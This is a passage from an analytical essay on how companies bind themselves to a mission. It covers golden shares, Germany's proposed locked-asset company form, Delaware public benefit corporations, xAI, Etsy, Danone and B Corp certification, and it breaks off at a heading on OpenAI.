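Any change to Sharetribe's articles of association requires the consent of all voting shareholders, so even a tiny holding is enough to block it. The Purpose Foundation has 0.01 per cent of the votes according to the case study's text and 1 per cent according to its diagram, but it can veto changes either way.

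The Purpose Foundation's golden share in Sharetribe lets it veto only changes to the articles that would undermine the principles of steward ownership. It has no say over operations or strategy. If Sharetribe doubled its fees, the golden share would not help the customers whom the founders wanted to protect. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership*, which describes the model in general, adds a veto over an attempted sale of the company. Sharetribe's case study doesn't list that veto separately, although the rules on who may hold A-shares would hinder a buyer.

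The holder of the golden share can block only changes to the ownership structure, and House of Beautiful Business' *Steward Ownership* explains that it has a duty to vote against them. Because the holder has so little discretion, the golden share is closer to a fixed rule than to a guardian like the old Ben & Jerry's board, which had to decide what its mission required. The holder is therefore unlikely to overreach, but also unlikely to notice drift that leaves the articles unchanged.

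American lawyers have built a more elaborate version. Thomas (2023), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, describes a Delaware public benefit corporation that gives managers all the votes, investors all the economic rights and an independent foundation the critical vetoes. He sees it as a remedy for mistrust between managers and investors, who each fear that the other will abandon the purpose or the profits.

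### What growth costs

A company that will not sell votes has to fund its growth from retained profit, debt or non-voting capital. Bosch and Zeiss had decades to build up profits. Zeiss has also partly avoided the limit by listing a subsidiary, the medical equipment maker Carl Zeiss Meditec, and keeping a majority of its shares. A young company has neither decades of profits nor a subsidiary to list. According to Ecosia's *Trees not profits*, the search engine, which spends its profits on planting trees, adopted a golden share in 2018 after its co-owner agreed to give up any right to recover his investment. Most companies can't plan on finding an investor who will accept those terms.

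Sharetribe's terms show what more ordinary investors want. In 2018 it sold 56,120 C-shares at €20 each, raising €1.12 million, and promised to buy them back at €100 within a target of ten years. An investor who waited the full ten years would earn

(100 ÷ 20)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 17.5 per cent a year.

Capping returns at five times cost removes a venture capital fund's reason to invest. Five times is a good return on an investment that succeeds, but the fund expects most of its investments to fail and needs the occasional one to return far more.

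The buyback would cost €5.6 million, and Sharetribe set aside 40 per cent of its annual profits to pay for it. It therefore needed about €14 million in total profit, before counting shares still held by earlier investors. According to the case study, published in 2021, Sharetribe had annual revenue of €1.8 million and had just had its first profitable year.

If Sharetribe misses the target, it must redeem the remaining shares at once, refinance, or put all its operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) toward the buyback until it is complete. Non-voting investors could therefore have a claim on all of those earnings. The founders would still choose the strategy, but they would have a strong reason to choose the most profitable one, for example by raising fees. A financing contract can thus restore the pressure for profit at the top of a company that separating votes from money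 weakens.

### Whom the stewards answer to

Michael Eilfort of Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, a German free-market think tank, criticizes the whole idea of steward ownership. In *„Verantwortungseigentum“ als Rechtsform für Unternehmen*, Eilfort (2026) argues that stewards bear little responsibility because they can lose no more than a small deposit and have no share in any gain. He expects this to produce either lasting inefficiency or managers who risk the company's assets on their "hobbies". Shareholders who dislike the managers can vote them out or sell to somebody who will, but stewards are often the managers themselves.

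People who use the model reply that stewards answer to each other and to the staff. At Sharetribe, the chief executive can dismiss employees, but the stewards can ask the chief executive to leave. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of a company as large as Bosch, though the chair, who comes from the owners' side, can break a tie. Stewards can also cite Hwang and Lund's theory that purpose can replace supervision by shareholders, although Hwang and Lund acknowledge that the kind of success they mean is hard to measure and that the evidence for it is partly anecdotal.

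These replies deal fairly well with lazy or incompetent managers, but less well with threats to the mission. Colleagues have strong reason to remove a chief executive who is ruining the company, but much less reason to remove one who is enriching it at customers' expense, particularly if some of those colleagues hold D-shares.

Eilfort's second complaint is about the people who run the model. He quotes the lawyer Samy Sharaf, who found in 2024 that Armin Steuernagel held leading posts in bodies that advise, finance and police steward-owned companies. At Sharetribe, for example, the Purpose team helped design the structure, the Purpose Foundation holds the veto share, and Purpose Ventures invested €200,000 in C-shares. The organisations replied that overlapping staff do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

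The conflict at Sharetribe is probably mild, because the veto covers so little. It would matter more if the company wanted to change its articles to suit its investors, since the veto holder would have close ties to one of them. The companies whose veto shares the Purpose Foundation holds elect a council, which must consent to any change in the foundation's definition of steward ownership. This protects the companies from the foundation changing the rules on its own, but it also gives them some power over the standard that binds them.

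### Germany's proposed legal form

German supporters want parliament to replace these workarounds with a dedicated legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with locked assets. The governing parties promised one in their 2025 coalition agreement, and the justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) outlined it in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). Under the plan, members could never pay profits out to themselves or anyone else, and those who left would get back at most what they had put in. No later vote could undo the lock. Auditors from the cooperative sector would check compliance every year or two. If the company closed, any surplus would go to another company of the same kind or to the treasury.

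This would be a stronger lock than a golden share, because it would rest on statute rather than on a contract with a private foundation. The ministries also want it to have no exceptions, so they would ban any financing whose return depends on profit. They argue that a lock with exceptions could not change anybody's incentives. Sharetribe's C-shares would probably be illegal under that rule. Read literally, the ban on payouts would also rule out the dividends that Bosch and Patagonia pay to their nonprofit owners.

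Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum, the lobby group behind the proposal, strongly objects to a ban on variable returns. Its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept des BMJV zur Einführung einer „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“* (2026) argues that the ban would make the form unusable for many companies. A start-up or a firm in trouble cannot promise fixed interest, and a fixed loan can create more short-term pressure than a share of profits. The group would accept a cap or a time limit on returns if investors had no votes. It is right about fixed loans, but Sharetribe's ten-year clause suggests that the ministries' worry is also reasonable.

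The ministries have considered requiring a sustainable or public-spirited purpose, and letting founders write further permanent rules into the articles, for instance about what the company does. The lobby group, Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum, opposes fixing the purpose. It points out that members could change the purpose or dissolve the company whenever they liked, and argues that each generation should be free to decide for itself. That is a defensible view of how to run a business, and it keeps founders from controlling a company long after they have left. But the proposed form would commit only the company's money and leave its mission open, so a maker of solar panels could switch to making weapons without breaking the asset lock.

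Parliament has not yet passed a law. In July the opposition Greens called for a bill as soon as possible. Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues (2026) complain in *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* that golden-share structures are expensive and legally uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with the Purpose Foundation's case for them as the cheap alternative. In August the German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) raised concerns about financing and permanent rules in *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). A November press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described the new form as a government plan.

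## Benefit corporations and the duty to balance profit with a public benefit

A benefit corporation's charter names a public benefit, but its investors keep their votes, their dividends and their right to sell. Germany's proposed company with locked assets would instead tie up the company's money and leave its mission open. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and 42 states had one by the end of 2023. Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), took effect in August 2013. It matters most because every benefit corporation whose shares had traded publicly was incorporated in Delaware, as Dammann (2024) found in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form, and each has an additional body to guard its mission.

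### Three interests without weights

The statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, asks little of the charter. The charter must say that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific benefit to people, communities or interests other than shareholders. The benefit can be artistic, religious, medical, scientific or almost anything else. Directors must then balance three things:

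- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute doesn't say how much weight each one deserves. Suppose a PBC sells water filters, and its stated benefit is safe drinking water for poor rural households. At today's price it supplies 50,000 households a year and earns $4 million. At a higher price it would supply only 30,000, but it would earn $10 million after giving its staff $1 million in pay rises. Shareholders and staff would gain $7 million between them, and 20,000 households would go without a filter. Raising the price is the better choice for a board that values one household's access at less than

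$7,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = $350 a year.

A director who puts the figure at $200 will vote for the rise, and one who puts it at $500 will vote against.

A court would accept either decision, because the duty regulates the board's process far more than the outcome. Under the statute, directors have done their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Many sensible people approve price rises, so this one would pass that last test. Directors who own shares would profit from it, but the statute doesn't treat share ownership alone as a conflict. The board would have trouble defending its decision if it had never asked what would happen to the households, or if it had abandoned them for a trivial gain.

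Directors of ordinary companies already have similar protection under the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to informed, disinterested decisions made in good faith. Dammann says the PBC test replaces the good faith requirement with a generously worded test of reasonableness.

### Who can sue

The households in the example could not sue, because under the statute directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Dammann gives the case of a PBC whose charter promises economic development in a particular city. If the company does nothing for the city, the city cannot sue.

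Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI's nonprofit means "all of humanity", according to Delaware News (2025). The PBC statute gives no official a comparable role, so a PBC has nobody like the attorney general who stopped the Hershey sale.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. A pension fund can easily meet the $2 million threshold. At an unlisted company only the 2 per cent threshold applies, so if the company is worth $50 billion, the plaintiffs would need $1 billion of stock. Shareholders that large can usually influence a board more quickly without suing.

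Shareholders who sued would also have little to win. They rarely lose money when a company neglects its public benefit, and may well gain, so there may be no damages to claim. Many charters also spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The 2013 statute let a PBC's charter provide that a disinterested failure to balance the three interests was neither disloyalty nor bad faith. Since 2020, this has applied to every PBC unless its charter provides otherwise.

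### The vote to leave

Delaware's legislature has also changed the rules for becoming a benefit corporation and for giving up that status. *Senate Bill No. 47* set the original thresholds, and *Senate Bill 75* (2015) and *Chapter 256* set the later ones.

| In force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of every class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of every class, voting or not |
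| August 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting shares | Two-thirds of the voting shares |
| July 2020 | A majority of the voting shares | A majority of the voting shares |

These percentages are of all outstanding shares, not just votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The board must also approve the change.

The 2013 thresholds required more support to take on a mission than to drop it. This was a strange design for a commitment device, which ought to be easy to adopt and hard to escape. But a useful side effect of requiring every class of shares to approve was that a founder could have given a charity an entire class of non-voting shares, letting it veto any attempt to leave, much as the holder of a golden share can. The 2015 amendment ended this by counting only voting shares, and counting them together rather than by class.

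The 2020 amendment removed the remaining protection, a rule that required a two-thirds vote to give up benefit corporation status. Under that rule, a founder with 35 per cent of the votes could block an exit alone, but now the founder needs half. The amendment also ended the two-thirds requirement for mergers that would turn investors' shares into shares of a company without the same mission.

The legislature's other changes suggest that it mainly wanted to make it easier to become a PBC. Until 2020, shareholders who opposed a conversion could in some cases require the company to buy their shares at a value set by a court. JD Supra's *2020 Delaware General Corporation Law* reports that this right may have deterred some companies from converting. The legislature abolished it in the same act that lowered the vote for both entry and exit, although it could have kept the two-thirds vote for exit.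 Delaware amended its corporate law again in 2026, but according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), the changes affect three sections outside the PBC rules.

The benefit corporation form is, by itself, a weak commitment device. A company must hold a vote and announce its departure in a public filing, which is more than a press release about values requires. But the shareholders who would profit from dropping the mission can release the company from it. Schelling saw the same weakness in promises people make to themselves. A company that wants a stronger commitment has to write it into its own charter.

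### Who adopts the form and who pays for it

Nobody knows how many benefit corporations exist, because states don't count them separately. The sociologist Ellen Berrey found at least 2,144 in April 2015 and later counted 7,704 formed between 2010 and 2018. Many were probably tiny.

Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied public benefit corporations (PBCs) that had attracted investors. They obtained a list of PBCs from Delaware's secretary of state and searched a commercial database for investments in them between 2013 and 2019. They found 295 companies that had raised more than $2.5 billion in total over 707 rounds. They left out Laureate Education, a for-profit university group that had raised several billion dollars by itself.

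The money came mostly from ordinary venture capital. Nine of the ten investors involved in the largest total rounds were conventional profit-seekers, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. The tenth, the Omidyar Network, also invests for social impact.

Dorff and colleagues then looked only at investors that had backed at least one PBC, and compared their 345 rounds for PBCs with their 21,984 rounds for other companies. This shows how the same investors treat the two kinds of company.

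| Stage of funding | Median round, PBC | Median round, other company |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (a short training programme for start-ups) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

Larger rounds remained less likely to go to PBCs after adjustments for stage, age, industry and year. Investors may be limiting how much they put into an unfamiliar legal form, or founders who choose it may run businesses that need less money. The study can't separate these explanations. Either explanation would be a concern for a company that needs billions.

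Businesses that sell to consumers made up only a third of the companies but received about half the money. Founders may adopt the label to impress shoppers, or shoppers may actually reward companies with a mission. A few unusual firms could also account for the difference, since the insurer Lemonade alone raised $480 million.

The willingness of profit-seeking funds to invest in PBCs is usually good news for the form, but it is little evidence that the form is a strong restraint. Dorff and colleagues point out that PBC shareholders have the same powers over the company as other shareholders, and that this reassures them. Investors would probably have been less willing to fund companies whose legal form seriously limited their returns.

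### Reports that outsiders may never see

At least every two years, a Delaware PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. It must include the board's objectives, the standards used to measure progress, factual information on results, and an assessment. The board picks the objectives and the standards, so the water filter company could measure litres filtered and not mention how many households it had stopped supplying.

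Many other states require more than Delaware. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) lists public annual reports, evaluation against an outside standard, and a director or officer responsible for the benefit, all of which are optional in Delaware. Because a Delaware PBC need not publish its statement, outsiders can't easily check whether it wrote one.

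Stricter rules have not guaranteed reports either. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) studied what benefit corporations were reporting and proposed changes to improve compliance. Murray also criticized the laws for leaving companies extremely free to choose what they report. Dorff and colleagues write that the state officials who run company registers had shown little interest in enforcing the reporting requirement.

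### The companies that listed

Laureate became the first listed PBC in February 2017. By the end of 2023 there had been 19, not counting shell companies that had yet to buy a business. Dammann read all their charters to see whether the charters made up for the statute's weaknesses. For the 17 with financial data, he compared each charter with those of 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years, 340 in all.

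Only four of the 19 PBCs required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause but did not use it for the mission. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit, and their boards had no more protection from shareholder pressure than those of ordinary companies.

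Nine of the 19 companies had shares with unequal voting rights, usually to keep founders in control. Counting these, 11 had some protection in their charters. Twelve held a B Corp certificate, directly or through subsidiaries. Dammann finds that, in all, 16 of the 19 used at least one "meaningful signaling device", and concludes that stricter legislation would be premature.

That total overstates how many companies made a lasting commitment. Dammann himself says a certificate covers past conduct and does not bind a company in future. Extra votes for founders protect the mission only while the founders believe in it. Of the three devices, only the larger-majority requirement protects the mission directly, and four companies had it.

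Another finding gives some support to his argument for patience. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had handled only one such offering, and those with more experience tended to write stronger charters. The result is tentative because it covers only 19 companies, but it suggests that some of the gaps were oversights.

Several listed PBCs have struggled. AppHarvest, which grew vegetables in large greenhouses in Kentucky, went bankrupt in 2023. Allbirds, which makes shoes from wool and recycled materials, had raised $78 million by the end of 2019, and its chief executive called the form a "win-win for shareholders and for the environment". By the end of 2023 its shares had fallen more than 90 per cent below their offer price. Neither case shows that the mission caused the losses, since many companies that listed in those years did badly. But a company can easily keep to its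 mission while doing so also benefits shareholders. A board in Allbirds' position has much more reason to look for savings in its environmental work, and the balancing test would let it make them.

### Veeva's vote

In January 2021, six months after Delaware lowered the threshold, shareholders of Veeva Systems approved the company's proposal to become a PBC, with about 99 per cent of the votes cast in favour. Veeva sells software to drug companies and had been listed since 2013. When the change took effect on 1 February, it became the first company already listed on a major stock exchange to convert. Kronos Advanced Technologies, a smaller company whose shares traded outside the main exchanges, had announced a similar plan in July 2020.

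Even Veeva's near-unanimous vote might have failed under the 2013 law, which required approval from 90 per cent of all outstanding shares, because some shareholders in a large listed company never vote. The lower threshold therefore had the effect its supporters wanted.

The conversion was also a very mild test. Veeva's charter commits it to making the industries it serves more productive and creating high-quality jobs where it operates. Drug companies buy its software to become more productive, so the first aim nearly describes its existing business. Shareholders gave up little by approving the conversion and could reverse it with a simple majority.

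### Permission for willing directors

Defenders of the form would say that these critics expect it to do something it was never meant to do. Michael Dorff interviewed people who had helped draft Delaware's law. According to AcaWiki's summary of his findings, *Why Public Benefit Corporations?*, the drafters' main goal was to offer entrepreneurs a form they wanted, and helping them to benefit society came second. On this view, the law lets shareholders who already want a mission say so, and protects directors who carry it out.

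Directors have reason to want this protection. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founder and the chief executive of the classified advertising site craigslist, who together controlled the company and had tried to defend its community-minded culture against eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors must promote the company's value "for the benefit of its stockholders". The directors of the water filter company, by contrast, could keep their price low, give up $6 million a year in profit, and openly say they were doing it for the households.

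Directors of ordinary companies can often reach the same result by saying that generosity pays in the long run. Dammann notes that even scholars who think Delaware law puts shareholders first agree that boards have wide latitude. The PBC form therefore helps directors mainly by letting them pursue a public benefit without having to claim that it will be profitable. This matters because the PBC statute contradicts the belief, which worried Hart and Zingales, that the law obliges directors to maximise the share price.

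The extent of that protection is less certain in a takeover, where it might matter most. Dorff and colleagues described the shortage of court decisions on PBC directors' duties as a main obstacle to wider use of the form. The statute's wording would support a board that rejected a high bid for the sake of its mission, but shareholders who wanted the money could replace the directors at the next election.

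The defence is therefore persuasive for companies whose owners continue to want the mission, but it doesn't cover cases where owners change their minds or never cared much about it.

### xAI's quiet exit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation for little more than a year. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, dates its formation to 9 March 2023. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. Nevada law required it to assess and publish its impact every year.

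xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on a CNBC report about the state's records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of betraying its founding mission. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later found the filings and accused xAI of using the label for publicity. According to a summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion, xAI never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer was still describing it in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025.

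It is hard to say whether xAI's conduct changed when it stopped being a benefit corporation. Its purpose was so broad that almost any successful technology company could claim to meet it, and without reports there is no earlier record to compare. The case is therefore weak evidence of drift in conduct, but much better evidence about the benefit corporation form. xAI dropped its legal promise to the public without needing the consent of anyone it was supposed to benefit, and hardly anyone noticed for about a year.

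## B Corp certification at Etsy and the legal mission at Danone

xAI had to file papers with the state of Nevada to stop being a benefit corporation. A company that wants to stop being a B Corp can simply let its certificate run out. The certificate comes from B Lab, an American nonprofit founded by three former Stanford roommates. B Lab also asks certified companies to change their legal documents, and in 2017 the online marketplace Etsy gave up its certificate because it would not do so. The French food group Danone wrote its purpose into its articles of association, the French equivalent of a charter, where it has outlasted the chief executive who championed it.

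### How certification works

For most of B Lab's history, a company answered a long questionnaire on its governance, workers, community, environment and customers, and needed 80 points to pass. No area had a minimum score, according to Linklaters, so a company that treated its staff well could make up for a poor environmental record. *Durability of the B Corp Certification* (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025) reports that annual fees ran from $1,000 to more than $50,000, depending on revenue.

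B Lab published tougher standards in April 2025, after a four-year consultation. Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as 'complete reimagining' of certification* (2025) reports that companies can no longer offset weak performance in one area with strong performance in another. B Lab has replaced the points score with requirements that companies must meet in each of seven areas, including climate, human rights and fair work. It also rejects any company that earns 1 per cent or more of its revenue from activities such as fossil fuel production, tobacco or weapons.

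Companies used to renew their B Corp certification every two years, then every three years from 2018. Under the new system, which existing B Corps have been joining since February 2026, they meet one set of requirements at the start and further ones in the third and fifth years. B Lab's *Guide to B Corp Recertification* says that an independent auditor checks each company and that a company with a major failing has six months to fix it.

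The legal change requires directors to consider everyone the company affects. A Delaware corporation can make the change by becoming a public benefit corporation. B Lab's guide to the requirement, *FR2*, says that most small companies must make the change before they certify, while larger ones have up to two years after certification where the law offers such a form. A large company can therefore use the B Corp logo before it has made this legal commitment.

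B Lab's *The legal requirement for Certified B Corporations* says the change makes a company "legally accountable" to workers, communities and the environment, even after it raises capital or changes leaders. That claim is too strong, because the guide says the additional rights "are only for shareholders", and in Delaware a majority of the voting shares can undo the change.

### Etsy lets its certificate go

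Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, became a B Corp in 2012. Union Square Ventures (USV), an early investor, supported the move. USV's *B Corporation* argues that the best long-term steward of a marketplace is a company that creates value for everyone who uses it, not just for shareholders. Delaware did not yet have a benefit corporation law, so Etsy could not legally become a benefit corporation at the time.

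When Etsy listed its shares on 16 April 2015, it had still not become a benefit corporation, although Delaware's law had been in force for almost two years. Hanson Bridgett's *Etsy's IPO* (2015) had pointed out the month before that if Etsy waited, its new shareholders would decide whether to convert, and that its B Corp certification would lapse in 2017 if they refused. Conversion then required approval from holders of 90 per cent of the shares. According to Posner (2015), Etsy warned investors that losing the certification could harm its reputation, so its directors knew of that risk.

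By February 2016 Etsy's shares had fallen more than 75 per cent. Maryland Smith (2016), a business school's magazine, attributed this largely to doubts about Etsy's business model, not its social commitments. Revenue growth slowed from 44 per cent at the beginning of 2015 to 25 per cent at the end of 2016 (Technical.ly, 2017).

The investor Black-and-White Capital then suggested that Etsy consider selling itself. In May 2017 two more investors, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3 and 3.7 per cent and urged it to look at its strategic options, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). On 2 May Etsy announced that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. The shares dropped 9 per cent the next day, to $10.41, according to a Barron's report quoted by Climateer Investing (2017). Etsy cut 230 jobs that year, 22 per cent of its staff.

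In November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp status. He called conversion a "complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. The process was untested, since Veeva's conversion was more than three years away. But the 2015 amendment had made it easier by cutting the required vote to two-thirds and, as Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* notes, by ending the right of objecting shareholders at some public companies to be bought out. TPG and Dragoneer together held 8 per cent, far less than the third needed to block a vote.

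Hostile newcomers were not entirely to blame for the decision. Etsy's chairman since May had been Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, the firm that had recommended certification. Etsy chose not to ask its shareholders to approve a conversion, which they might have refused.

Etsy kept at least some of its social programmes. The month before, it had adopted its own impact strategy under the slogan "Keep Commerce Human". In a report on Etsy's social and environmental impact for 2017, the chief executive called the business model and the impact strategy "mutually reinforcing". They may have been, but Etsy was now choosing its own goals and judging its own results. The case is clearer evidence that Etsy lost a commitment than that its conduct got worse.

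Etsy's share price passed $200 in 2021, after the pandemic had pushed shoppers online, and had lost most of that gain by 2024. Neither movement is much evidence of the certificate's effect, because new managers, a smaller staff and the pandemic all affected the company after 2017. The earlier fall happened while Etsy was still a B Corp, but its growth was also slowing then. NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) argues that social responsibility was not one of them.

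### Danone's legal mission

France created the *société à mission*, a company with a social purpose in its articles, in a 2019 law known as PACTE. Petit (2023), in *Affaire Danone*, lists what a company has to do:

- adopt a statement of purpose;
- put social and environmental objectives in its articles;
- set up a mission committee to monitor them;
- have an independent body verify the results;
- declare its status to the commercial court.

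In June 2020, Danone became the first listed company to adopt the form, with more than 99 per cent of its shareholders in support, according to WBCSD's *Shareholders unanimously vote for Danone* (2020). Its purpose is "bringing health through food to as many people as possible". Its four objectives concern healthier products, the environment, employees' say in decisions, and inclusive growth.

In *Incorporating Purpose*, Segrestin, Levillain and Hatchuel contrast this form with the benefit corporation, which leaves a company's governance unchanged. The French committee is a modest addition, since it can criticise managers in public but cannot overrule or dismiss them. If a company misses its objectives, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to stop it from calling itself a *société à mission*. Shareholders can also remove the purpose from the articles, which in a French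 public company requires two-thirds of the votes at a meeting.

Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, had led the move. Within months the British fund Bluebell Capital, and then the American firm Artisan Partners, complained that Danone was performing worse than Nestlé and Unilever. In November 2020, five months after adopting the new objectives, Danone announced a reorganisation that would cut 2,000 jobs, about 400 of them in France.

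The investors were still dissatisfied. Danone's board first agreed to split Faber's two jobs between two people, and Danone (2021) quoted him on 1 March as "pleased" with the arrangements, but he lost both jobs two weeks later.

Investors who liked Danone's mission could still have wanted a different chief executive. Some directors had been worried since the company lowered its sales forecast in 2019, and one manager complained that when Faber visited a country, he went to see the farmers and did not review the business. Many people took Faber's departure as proof that a listed company cannot have a mission, a reading Petit finds too simple. An analyst quoted in FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) called the departure a "positive step" and expected more attention to profitable activities.

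Danone kept its legal mission after Faber's removal. In its statement on the removal, Danone (2021) said the board believed in combining high performance with its "unique model of a purpose-driven company". A board can say this without acting on it, but more than five years later the purpose, the objectives and the committee are still in place, as Danone's page on its legal status shows. The company also completed the worldwide B Corp certification that it had begun under Faber.

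Segrestin and colleagues argue that a purpose outside the articles is easy to set aside when shareholders change their minds or are replaced. Danone's experience fits that argument but is only a weak test of it, because in Petit's account the funds demanded new leadership and better returns, not the removal of the purpose from the articles.

### What the mission committee found

The committee's chair, Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, said in 2021 that its first report showed "how much work we have ahead of us" (Danone, 2021). According to Petit, the committee found in its next two reports that Danone had met or exceeded its objectives in 2021 and 2022, and recommended raising some of them, particularly those on protecting vulnerable people in the supply chain. In its April 2026 report, the committee found that Danone had met or exceeded most of the objectives for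 the first phase, according to OneStop ESG's *How Danone Is Rebuilding Food Sustainability Around Health, Farmers and Nature*.

These findings depend on how demanding the objectives were. Danone broke its broad aims down into yearly milestones, and a company can make itself look successful by choosing easy ones. One of Danone's new health targets for 2030 is below the level it had already reached in 2025. Danone says openly that it aims to preserve a strong performance, which is reasonable, but meeting that target will not show progress. Other targets were harder, and Danone (2025) reported to the European Union that its 2024 results still fell short of some of its nutrition goals for 2025.

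The committee also overlaps with the company. Of the seven members Danone lists, one is an employee and another, Lise Kingo, sits on Danone's board. But the committee publishes its report every year and an independent body checks it at least every two years, neither of which Delaware requires.

These facts show fairly well whether the mission committee survived, but they are weak evidence of whether Danone gave up profit for its purpose, because healthier food often sells well. Better evidence would be a case where Danone withdrew a profitable product after the committee condemned it.

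### Who leaves, and what happens after a sale

Etsy was one of many firms to give up B Corp certification. Steiner and colleagues counted 7,598 firms that had certified by the end of 2022, of which 1,849, or 24 per cent, had left. A quarter of those that left had closed and 5 per cent had merged or reorganised. The other 70 per cent, about one in six of all the firms that had ever certified, were still in business without the certificate.

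The lifetime rate of departure is probably higher, because many firms joined in the last years of the data and had not yet come up for renewal. A company that first certified in 2021, for example, did not have to renew until 2024, after the data end. This may also explain part of the decline in departures that Steiner and colleagues report.

Small and young firms are more likely to drop out of B Corp certification, according to Birkbeck's *Are you truly sustainable?*, a summary of a research talk. It also reports that a firm's sustainability performance does not seem to make a difference. *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns* (Peprah and Baker, 2025) distinguished firms that left by choice from those that missed the 80-point mark, and found voluntary exits more likely among firms that had certified three or more times. Companies that stay certified do not necessarily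 improve. *B Corp Certification and Its Impact on Organizations Over Time* (Villela, Bulgacov and Morgan, 2019) followed four high-scoring Brazilian B Corps and found that none had made a plan to raise its score.

None of these studies shows whether companies keep their scores after they are bought, although the data used by Steiner and colleagues could help to answer this because they include a score for each certification. A B Corp must tell B Lab about a change of control within 90 days, and B Lab may then order an audit, but it cannot stop the sale or restrain the buyer. Some buyers value the certificate. Danone bought the baby food maker Happy Family, already a B Corp, in 2013 and then certified its own subsidiaries one at a time (Fortune, 2020). But Ben & Jerry's is also a B Corp, and its certification did not keep its independent directors on the board.

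### Dr. Bronner's and the drift of a certifier

In February 2025 the American soap maker Dr. Bronner's, which had the highest score of any B Corp, announced that it would not renew its certification because it thought B Lab had drifted from its own mission. B Lab had begun a campaign in 2020 to attract multinationals, and more than 90 companies with revenue above $1 billion have since certified. Dr. Bronner's objected in particular to the certification of Unilever Australia and two Nestlé businesses, one of them the coffee brand Nespresso. Nespresso faced accusations in 2020 that some of its suppliers in Guatemala employed young children, according to BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. Nespresso said at the time that it had zero tolerance of child labour.

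Dr. Bronner's pressed B Lab for years before dropping its B Corp certification. Progressive Grocer's *Dr. Bronner's Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification* reports that the company signed an open letter with other B Corps in 2022 and privately warned B Lab in January 2023 that it would probably leave. Its main demand was that multinationals have independent inspectors certify their major agricultural supply chains.

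The new standards, published two months after the announcement, did not include that demand. Dr. Bronner's (2025) still called them a "definite improvement" and praised the minimum requirements in every area, but it also found weak spots. For example, a company paying the minimum wage could satisfy the living wage rule by writing a plan to pay a living wage eventually, keeping wages in line with inflation, and adding a bonus of one month's pay.

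B Lab answers that it did not change its standards to accommodate large companies, which have to meet more requirements than small ones. It also argues that the movement needs to include these companies because their impact is so large. This is a serious argument, since a slight improvement at Nestlé could matter more than a perfect score at a company the size of Dr. Bronner's. Dr. Bronner's also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it competes with some of these multinationals and wants a tiered logo that would set the best performers apart.

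B Lab gains from admitting large companies, though, so it has reason to be wary of its own judgement. Its fees rise with a company's revenue, and large members make its logo better known. The consumers who rely on the logo had no vote on which companies B Lab admitted. Tougher standards are evidence against simple drift, but the rules for the third and fifth years will be a better test, because B Lab will then have to decide whether to expel large members that have not done what they planned.

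## OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can remove the company's directors, whereas B Lab can at most withdraw its logo. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, but most of the directors who did so had left within a week. OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan after two state attorneys general intervened.

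### From donations to capped returns

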